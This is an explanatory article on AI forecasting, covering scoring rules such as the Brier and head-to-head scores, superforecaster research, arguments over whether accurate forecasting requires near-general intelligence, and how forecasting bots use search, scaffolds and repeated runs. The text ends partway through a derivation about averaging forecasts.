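# Forecasting with AI: does accurate prediction of world events require near-general intelligence?

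## Forecasting questions, scores and the best human forecasters

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate how likely future events are, such as a change of government or a cut in interest rates. The best systems run on language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Around the model sits a scaffold, a program that makes it search for news, reason, repeat its forecast and combine the results. By October 2026 such systems had drawn level with elite human forecasters on one public benchmark, as Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

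An AI system that matches good human forecasters may need something close to general intelligence, depending on what exactly the forecasters predict and what their scores measure. One reason to think so is that people who forecast well need to know something about politics, economics, law and human motives, and have to cope with situations that have no close precedent.

### What forecasters predict

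A forecasting question is a question about a future event with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. For example, in March 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict...* (2025), a question about when such a deal would take effect. Forecasters divided a total probability of 100% among five answers: the four quarters of 2025 and "Not before 2026".

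Most of the text under the question covers cases that honest readers might later dispute. A signed agreement does not count until it takes effect. Both governments must declare the ceasefire, and it must prohibit offensive operations everywhere, so a humanitarian corridor or a truce in one region is not enough. A ceasefire still counts if it is later violated or collapses after a day. The deadline is midnight, Ukrainian time, at the start of 1 January 2026. No such ceasefire came, and RAND settled the question as "Not before 2026" on 2 January, a step forecasters call resolution.

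When the question closed, the crowd gave the right answer a 98% probability, but this was an easy forecast because little could still change by late December. Earlier, when the outcome was still open, the crowd forecast was at one point 30%, with a spread from 20% to 44%, on a yes-or-no version of the question at Metaculus, a public forecasting platform (*Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?*, 2024).

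Ceasefires are contested events, meaning that informed people disagree about them and have no settled statistical model to consult. Tomorrow's rain is not contested, because meteorologists have physical models that they check against the weather every day. Many economic series are similar, because a forecaster can predict them fairly well from last month's value and the usual size of a monthly change. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI forecasters on both kinds of question. One of its templates is whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and a conflict database records the past numbers. Another example is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, for which there is no comparable series to extend.

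A Metaculus question from March 2026 illustrates the work involved in forecasting. The Pentagon had designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of government contracts, and the question was whether the designation would still stand on 1 May. In *Anthropic vs USG*, a forecaster describes building a model of the court cases and running it 200,000 times. The forecaster found only six companies that had sued over comparable listings. Two of them had won injunctions, after 39 and 62 days, and Anthropic had 53 days between filing its suits and the deadline. The first version of the model gave a 14% chance that the designation would stand. The forecaster then realised that the designation rested on two statutes, that challenges to them belonged in different courts, and that a win in one court might leave the other exclusion in force. Accounting for this raised the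 estimate to 43%, close to the Metaculus crowd's 50%. The designation did still stand on 1 May.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take the stated probability *f*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the Anthropic case, the forecast of 43% scored 0.32, and the discarded forecast of 14% would have scored 0.74.

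The squaring matters, because simpler rules reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has an example in which the score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so that higher is better. Someone who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%. The Brier score offers no such temptation. Suppose the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

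*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so reporting the probability they believe gives them the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The other term remains even when the forecaster knows the exact odds. On events with a real chance of 80%, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.16.

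### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but it can take little skill. Roughly 70% of questions on Metaculus end in No, so someone who said 30% every time, without reading the questions, would be almost perfectly calibrated there and would score 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

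On 200 questions, 60 of which end in Yes, a second forecaster might say 90% on 50 and 10% on the other 150. If 45 of the 50 events happen and 15 of the 150, this forecaster is exactly as well calibrated as the first but gets a better score, 0.09, entirely because they told the likely events apart from the unlikely ones.

Poor calibration is also easier to correct than a failure to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If the events a forecaster rates at 90% happen only 75% of the time, anyone with the forecaster's record can treat later 90% forecasts as 75%. No such correction helps when a forecaster gives every event a 30% chance.

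### Comparing two forecasters

A Brier score means little to someone who does not know how hard the questions were. Harford's example is that Scottish independence within weeks is much easier to judge than whether Vladimir Putin will still be president of Russia at the end of 2030. The date of the forecast matters too, as the ceasefire question showed. The cleanest remedy is to have both forecasters answer the same questions at the same moment and to score one against the other. Metaculus does this with the head-to-head score:

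Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*a* / *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the first did worse. Suppose the first forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the second gives it 80%. If the event happens, the first forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −13.4. If it does not happen, the two gave 30% and 20% to the actual outcome, so the first forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 40.5.

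If 80% was the correct figure, the forecaster who said 70% loses four times in five, but the occasional large gain offsets most of those losses, so the average is about −2.6 per question. Such contests are noisy enough that it would take around 280 questions like this one for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

The two scores also differ near certainty, where a reckless forecaster can have a tolerable Brier score but a very bad logarithmic score. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the logarithmic score falls by another 230 points. If the event does happen, the same move raises the logarithmic score by only 0.9 points.

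### Superforecasters and Pros

Much of the evidence on human forecasting skill comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting testable predictions from professional analysts in the 1980s. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states. They were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But they had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no competition to win.

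In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting contest between five research programmes. It eventually covered more than 200 questions, on subjects from the price of Brent crude to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. IARPA used Brier scores to pick the winner. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year the project moved the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of 12.

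*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters' accuracy held up two years in a row. Several experts whom the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average, because in a crowd of thousands some people will have an excellent year by luck. Instead, their combined forecasts in the second year beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. It is harder to tell how much of this was talent, because the superforecasters worked in teams of able colleagues and knew that they had been singled out. Tetlock and colleagues had not yet tested how they would have done without the label.

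Metaculus pays some users with excellent records on the platform, called Pros, to forecast. According to an early profile, the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, Pros need scores in the top 2% of users, at least a year of forecasting and a habit of explaining their reasoning in writing. Schoenegger starts from simple base rates. To forecast when Queen Elizabeth II's reign would end, for example, one would ask how often British monarchs abdicate and how long people of that age usually live, and then adjust for her good health. He says such models never make up more than half of his forecast, and the rest comes from background reading. He also acknowledged that 18 months of good results did not yet prove a lasting skill.

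Even the best human forecasts contain a good deal of error. When Karger and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121, where lower is better. Harford notes that 0.096 is about the score someone would get by giving 69% to events that all happened and 31% to events that all didn't. Some of this error would remain for any forecaster, since the events themselves are uncertain.

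### Turning many opinions into one number

The median of a set of forecasts is the middle one when they are put in order. Forecasts of 10%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 90% have a median of 30%, which would be the same if the outlying 90% were 45%. The Metaculus crowd forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to Metaculus, it beats most of its contributors because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often than their individual forecasts.

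The Good Judgment Project also pushed the crowd's average forecast away from 50%. If several people arrive at 70% from different pieces of evidence, all the evidence together supports a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns 70% (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9). Tetlock and colleagues credit statistical methods of this kind with a 35% improvement over plain averaging. Recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each brought an improvement of roughly 10%. A large part of the project's accuracy therefore came from arithmetic applied to people's forecasts after they had made them.

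In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 14 cents, traders can read the price as a probability of 14%. In March 2026, a Polymarket contract on Anthropic and the Pentagon reaching a deal before May traded at about that price. The model in *Anthropic vs USG* implied a much lower chance. Anyone who trusted the lower figure could have sold the contract at 14 cents, expecting to profit on average, and enough selling would have pushed the price down. Unlike a median of forecasts, which weights everyone equally, a market price depends on how much money people bet.

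Tetlock has given differing assessments of how well prediction markets perform. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, collects statements in which he says that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, apparently in Brier score, and that superforecaster teams beat the markets by another 15% to 30%. In the 2014 paper, he and his colleagues judged teams and markets about equally helpful.

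### Near-general intelligence

Near-general intelligence means the ability to reason about almost any subject, including unfamiliar ones, at the level of a capable person. It is similar to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including hearing, speed and the storage of new long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model from 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for memory storage.

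Near-general intelligence is a less demanding standard. A system that cannot hear and forgets each conversation could still meet it if it reasons well about whatever it reads. The closest of the ten abilities to this standard is what Hendrycks and colleagues call on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems for which learned habits are not enough.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites an earlier framework by Morris and colleagues that distinguishes depth (performance on particular tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks). A good Brier score on election questions is evidence of depth. A forecasting record is evidence of the breadth that near-general intelligence requires only to the extent that the questions differ from one another and from the system's training data.

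## The arguments that forecasting needs general reasoning, and the arguments against

People who link forecasting with general intelligence may be making any of three claims. The first is that accurate forecasting across all subjects requires near-general intelligence. The second is that a good record on the questions people use as tests is enough to show near-general intelligence. The third, and weakest, is that better reasoners usually forecast better, with exceptions in both directions.

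Forecasting on all subjects might require general reasoning even if no existing test does. In that case, a good score on one of these tests would not show that a system can reason generally. Similarly, anyone who can drive safely everywhere must be able to cope with ice, but ten years without an accident in Cairo do not show that a driver can.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claims outright in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence" and treat progress on it as a clear sign of movement towards AGI. All five work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents for research and forecasting, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Their results support only the modest claim. On 1,499 questions, more capable language models had better (lower)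 Brier scores. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179.

### Forecasting as an AI-complete problem

Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if a machine that could solve it could also do any intellectual work a person can. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, the hardest in a large family of problems studied in complexity theory. A fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole family, because every problem in the family can be translated into that one, a step theorists call a reduction.

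Reasoning problems in general seem reducible to forecasting, because almost any of them can be turned into a question about what someone will find or decide. For example, a panel of experts could spend three months examining a long computer program and then publish a verdict on whether it has a security flaw. A forecaster could be asked today for the probability that the verdict will be yes. A forecaster who reliably answers close to 100% when the verdict turns out to be yes, and close to 0% when it turns out to be no, has in effect done the panel's work.

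Problems with longer answers take more questions. If the panel will publish a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the forecaster can say whether it will be above 500, then whether it will be above 250 or above 750, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough.

The reduction works only if "accurate" means confident and right. A forecaster who knew that half of such programs have flaws could answer 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without looking at any of them. The method also produces a forecast of the panel's decision, which may be wrong, so if the experts are going to miss a flaw, the best forecast is that they will find none.

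With those limits, the reduction is a sound argument that accuracy on *all* forecasting questions requires near-general intelligence. It is a much weaker argument about accuracy on a limited set of questions. Similarly, a multiple-choice exam can include almost any problem, so whether passing one shows general reasoning ability depends on which problems it included.

Real question sets contain few disguised reasoning problems. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts, with deadlines before the end of the year. About 70% of the questions are about government and regulatory action, diplomacy or court cases, and most of the rest are about markets, sport, hurricanes and rocket launches. None of the 12 topic groups consists of mathematical, scientific or engineering problems, though the researchers acknowledge that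 their news sources favour current affairs over science and technology.

Court cases, 10% of the total, are closest to the kind of question the reduction requires, since a ruling depends partly on which legal argument is better. But a forecaster can partly predict even these rulings from how often the court sides with the government. IARPA's questions in the first years of its tournament were similar. One was whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011.

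### Breadth, strategy and one-off events

A more practical argument is that a forecaster who does well on both Greek debt and North Korean nuclear tests can't be relying on expertise in either one. To test whether skill carries over in this way, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people through two years of the IARPA tournament and sorted its 199 questions by region, length and form of answer. People who did well on one type of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the differences between forecasters.

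Tetlock's earlier study of political experts supports the same conclusion. In figures collected in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), experts who were well calibrated inside their specialty tended to be well calibrated outside it, with a correlation of 0.39 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relationship). It made almost no difference how relevant the experts thought their expertise was to a question.

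This is decent evidence that human forecasting skill is general, at least within politics and economics, but weaker evidence that a language model's skill is. A person who knows a fair amount about 12 different fields has probably shown curiosity and an ability to learn. A language model was trained on text about all of them, so it may have broad knowledge without broad reasoning ability.

Many forecasting questions also depend on people who plan and react to each other. Whether two governments agree on a ceasefire depends on what each thinks the other will accept, and both have reasons to mislead. Traders in a prediction market have to think about each other too, because to profit they have to find a wrong price, which usually means working out what the others have missed. If predicting intelligent people meant reproducing their thinking, a forecaster would need to be about as intelligent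 as they are.

Predicting what people will do often doesn't require modelling their reasoning. Someone who plays chess badly can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing any of the moves. Governments also have habits, budgets and election dates, all of which a forecaster can use without knowing what a minister is thinking. Modelling someone's reasoning matters most when the outcome depends on a particular choice that could easily go either way, and nobody forecasts those cases very well.

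The last of these arguments concerns one-off events. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) compare an intelligence analyst with a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist can fit a statistical model to test results and histories from thousands of patients. An analyst forecasting how the Syrian civil war will affect neighbouring countries has only that war and some earlier conflicts, which differ from it and from each other. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a partial precedent for whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but circumstances have changed a great deal since 1962. The forecaster has to judge which differences matter, because no data set settles that.

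It would be a mistake to read every one-off question this way, though.

A forecaster who can see a market price may copy it. *The Copier Line*, a forum post on the benchmark ForecastBench, cites a model whose forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the benchmark supplied. Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, had earlier pointed out the correlation.

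### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to support the claim that forecasting needs general reasoning. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple program could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences. He considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

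Legg proved that a predictor *p* able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself be about that complex:

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

Here *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that does the same job as the predictor, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*.

For any predictor, the proof constructs an infinite sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous symbols. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence. But the program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence can be only slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must have complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much below *n*.

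The theorem has little bearing on forecasting world events. A forecaster has to do well only on events that occur, not on every sequence a program could generate. Program length is also a poor measure of intelligence, because adding a long table of old election results lengthens a program without improving its reasoning. Legg's predictors have unlimited data and computing time and may make any finite number of mistakes before they start predicting correctly, whereas a person forecasting a ceasefire has only a few precedents and a deadline.

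Other results in the same paper count against using the theorem this way. A very simple predictor can eventually predict some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and then contains only zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will eventually be right. Legg also showed that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. If some program can write the first *n* symbols of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*, then one short, fixed predictor can learn it, given enough time.

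The contrarian sequence has a real-world counterpart in a government that reads a public forecast of its next move and then does something else. Stating probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the government can choose whichever option the forecaster thought less likely. But this defeats any forecaster, however intelligent, so it isn't evidence that forecasting needs intelligence.

### What predicts accuracy in people

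If forecasting draws on general reasoning, people who do better on intelligence tests should forecast better, and they do, by a modest margin. Mellers and colleagues tested 743 participants on pattern recognition, numeracy, political knowledge and the ability to resist tempting wrong answers, then compared the results with two years of Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who did better on a test tended to forecast more accurately.

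| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often people updated their forecasts | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence (tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge (tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Squaring the correlations shows that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy and updating for about 24%. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for updating and time spent, so diligence seems to have mattered more. Pattern recognition also mattered less as the tournament went on, with its correlation falling from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50.

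However, updating helps partly because someone who returns to a question a week before the deadline knows more than someone who answered only in the first week. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Diligence therefore explains much of a forecaster's tournament ranking, but less of the quality of a single forecast.

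The correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is probably stronger in the wider population than in this study. Everyone in the study had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average score on one reasoning test was close to that of MIT students. Correlations shrink when people in a group differ little on the trait being measured, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

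Later studies found similar results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 volunteers and 188 questions from a later IARPA tournament. Intelligence, thinking style, knowledge and background together explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed 89 correlations from 16 papers and found a median size of 0.23. Past accuracy was usually the best predictor. In one sample of 515 forecasters, accuracy on a random half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other half.

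*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. But the test includes real forecasting questions, so it partly predicts forecasting accuracy from forecasting performance. In an earlier version, the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%, according to *Telling the Future*, a newsletter by a Good Judgment Project participant. The test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

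Two narrower skills, using base rates and revising a probability correctly when new evidence arrives, predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Forecasting in people therefore seems to depend on both general ability and specialised skills, and an AI system could in principle acquire much of the specialised skill without the general ability.

Research on superforecasters fits this mixture. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* attributes their success to ability, task-specific skill, motivation and a stimulating environment, and concludes that the project partly discovered and partly created them. Members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. *How generalizable is good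 judgment?* reports that superforecasters also tied with or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of judgment unrelated to world events, such as whether they gave similar answers to similar cases.

None of these studies can test whether forecasting requires near-general intelligence, because every participant already had it and they differed only slightly in ability. The best evidence on what a forecaster without general reasoning could achieve comes from simple statistical rules.

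### Simple rules against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared expert judgment with statistical formulas on tasks such as diagnosing patients and deciding whom to parole. Both had the same information, and the formulas almost always tied or won. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues recount that later reviews confirmed the result, although the advantage was small. In one review across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, it was about an eighth of a standard deviation.

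These fields have many similar past cases, so Meehl's result might not extend to politics. Tetlock's early research, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), suggests that it partly does, since the political experts he studied also had trouble beating simple models. They often struggled to beat even chance when forecasting events up to five years ahead, such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev or whether apartheid would end without violence. The better-calibrated experts tended to be those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, rather than hedgehogs, who explained events with one big idea. Experts in demand with the media and governments tended to be more overconfident.

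The experts' loss to a formula may reflect their own weaknesses more than the nature of forecasting. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project did far better than chance, and their forecasts were on the right side of 50% on about three-quarters of days. But the formulas show that a forecaster can get a respectable score without understanding the subject.

Base rates account for much of this. If a type of event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the set by Bosse and colleagues, 29% of questions ended in Yes, a share similar to Metaculus's, so saying 29% every time would have achieved more than a third of the best model's improvement over always saying 50%. A slightly better rule would be to assume that things stay as they are unless there is a strong reason in the news to expect change.

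Mellers, McCoy and colleagues report an analysis of why training, teamwork and the elite teams improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. More than half of the improvement came from a reduction in noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. The researchers had expected people to become less biased or better informed. A computer program can reduce noise without any insight, by averaging repeated forecasts.

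Simple rules are good at combining evidence, but somebody has to choose the rule. In Meehl's studies, people decided which facts about a patient might matter. In the Anthropic case, counting how often companies won injunctions was easy once the forecaster had decided which companies were comparable, and the larger correction came from noticing that two statutes were involved. Finding the evidence and recognising when a familiar pattern no longer applies may still take general reasoning.

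### Observations that would tell the claims apart

A useful experiment would mix ordinary forecasting questions with the kind of problem the reduction relies on, reasoning problems phrased as forecasts. A forecaster might have to predict whether an unfamiliar program will crash when someone runs it next Tuesday, or whether referees will find an error in a new proof. If a system matches superforecasters on diplomacy but does no better than base rates on these problems, its accuracy on ordinary questions does not show near-general intelligence. Accurate forecasting on all subjects could still require near-general intelligence, because this system would not be accurate on all subjects.

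To refute the claim that forecasting requires general reasoning, someone would need to find a system that forecasts well on both kinds of question but cannot reason about unfamiliar problems in other settings. Given the reduction, such a system is hard to imagine, except perhaps one that has picked up clues about the answers.

Researchers can also measure how much reasoning an existing test rewards by comparing the best forecasters with a simple method that uses only the base rate, the current state of affairs and the time left. If the simple method scores almost as well, a high score on that test is weak evidence of intelligence of any kind. It is fairer to choose questions in advance on which informed people think change is a serious possibility, and to score all of them, than to score only those where something surprising happened, which would favour forecasters who always predict upheaval.

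The modest claim, that forecasting and general ability go together, needs evidence from many systems. One informative case would be a small language model trained heavily on forecasting and nothing else. If its Brier score improves but its performance on other reasoning tasks doesn't change, then forecasting can improve without general ability, and a correlation between them across ordinary models may only reflect that developers usually improve everything at once.

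## How an AI forecaster is built

In 2022 Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a set of questions from forecasting tournaments and news articles from before each outcome. The language models of the time did far worse on these questions than human crowds. By 2024 Halawi and colleagues had built a system with most of the parts that AI forecasters still use. A language model wrote search queries, read the articles they returned and made several forecasts, which the system combined. But the model wrote all its queries at once, so it could not run new searches based on what it read.

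AI systems that enter forecasting tournaments, usually called bots, now follow the same steps with stronger models and more searching. Metaculus publishes the prompt (the written instructions) for its own bots. It ran 65 in spring 2026, and nearly all differed only in their language model. Less is public about the company Cassi's system, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines it.

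*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. This example shows what each step has to achieve.

### Reading the rules and splitting the question

The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days before the question's window opened, so that strike did not count. A bot that skims the rules could easily find news of a strike and forecast a probability close to 100%.

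Metaculus guards against this in its prompt, which includes the question, some background, the resolution rules, the fine print and a statement that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied". One bot maker left such a statement out and lost about 90 points, according to Metaculus's *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*. These are peer scores, which compare a bot with the rest of the field, so zero is average. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, also takes screenshots of the web pages linked in the rules and passes them to a model.

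Cassi's system next generates sub-questions and search queries. For the strike, useful sub-questions would include how the union's talks with the government were going and what the union had done after earlier warning strikes. Some systems hand such questions to subagents, which are copies of the model with a narrower task. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a FutureSearch system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources.

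### Searching for news and data

The main choice in searching is whether to send a fixed batch of queries or let the model choose each query after reading the earlier results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 498 ForecastBench questions. Without any search, the system had a Brier score of 0.123. With the better of two search services, a batch of three queries improved the score to 0.117, and choosing each query in turn improved it to 0.114. With the other service, the batch scored 0.122, hardly better than no search, and choosing each query in turn scored 0.118.

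Search made a much larger difference on 64 live prediction markets in August 2025. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored better than the system did without search, so confident forecasts based on old information can be worse than uninformed ones.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found that the value of repeated searching depends on the question. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, search improved the Brier score from about 0.098 to 0.052, and a batch of five queries worked as well as repeated searching. On questions about statistical series, such as whether a share price will rise, the model scored about 0.15 with repeated searching, 0.23 with the batch, and 0.16 with no search or tools, so the batch made its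 forecasts worse. These Brier scores are converted from Murphy's index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Long searches are difficult because the model has to keep track of more and more articles. After each search, Murphy's system rewrites a short note containing its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Removing the note worsened the Brier score from about 0.052 to 0.065 on market questions and from 0.146 to 0.175 on statistical ones.

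Some models also benefit more than others from doing their own research. On Liptay and colleagues' 1,417 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored better when it did its own research (0.131) than when it was given research summaries prepared in advance (0.153). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way (0.143 and 0.141). The choice of search company seems to matter much less. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the same model to 11 bots with different search set-ups and found no clear difference between the best ones.

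### From evidence to a probability

Before giving a probability, a model following Metaculus's prompt writes down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

In the Nigerian case, it was easy to see how the question could resolve Yes. The union had announced an ultimatum, then a warning strike, then an indefinite strike, and its president said there would be "no going back". Mainly for these reasons, Claude Opus 4.6, using a simpler prompt than Metaculus's, gave Yes a 72% chance on one run and 75% on another. But at the same press conference, the union's president had said that the union would meet later to decide when an indefinite strike should begin.

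A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues built for the study gave 30%. Its output included two points: the two sides had made progress on five of the seven demands, and the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December. The 72% forecast scored 0.52 and the 30% forecast scored 0.09.

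Metaculus's prompt doesn't require a base rate, but some bot makers build one in. One wrote a library of historical frequencies for different types of question. The bot starts from the relevant frequency before the model reads any news, and limits how far the model can move the forecast from it. But the past frequency may no longer apply. Liptay and colleagues had experienced human forecasters review some of Opus's worst forecasts, and one recurring error was that Opus kept using a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it.

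The more accurate system's written explanations also differed from those of ordinary agents. Of its explanations, 38% prominently featured reasons the forecast might be wrong, compared with 10% of Opus's. Some of this gap exists because the researchers gave the more accurate system a fixed format for its explanations.

The effect of the prompt's wording varies. A long prompt full of forecasting advice made no difference to Opus when it did its own research, but improved Gemini's score on prepared research from 0.141 to 0.129.

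### The model, its reasoning effort and the scaffold

Until the middle of 2025, the choice of language model mattered far more than anything built around it. In that year's second quarter, a standard Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o3 finished 2nd out of 96. The best standard bot came 14th out of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

By fall 2025 nearly everyone was using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds became visible. The top five bots beat a plain bot running the same model by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Metaculus (2026) estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so it equates a good scaffold with around nine months of model progress. This probably overstates the benefit of a typical scaffold, because the comparison used the five best bots from a large field and some of their lead must have been luck.

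The best model is harder to identify. Liptay and colleagues ranked Opus 4.6 first among four agents that did their own research, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.151) and xAI's Grok 4.20 (0.165). When the models worked from prepared research and the same simple prompt, Gemini came first, which suggests that Opus's advantage was in finding evidence. But among bot makers in spring 2026, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was most strongly linked with success, while using an Opus model was not linked with it. Liptay and colleagues' ranking is more reliable because every agent had the same tools and questions.

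Most models also have a setting that controls how much they reason before they answer. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in this setting, and the bot with the higher setting scored better in every pair. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 peer points with high effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, the higher setting would win all eight times once in 256 tries. The pairs are not fully independent, however, since all the bots answered the same questions. Murphy found no significant difference between medium and high effort for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit may level off.

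### Combining several forecasts

A model often gives different answers when it forecasts the same question again. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on 200 difficult questions, and on 38% of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. Averaging helps with this, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. On any question,

average Brier score of the forecasts = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

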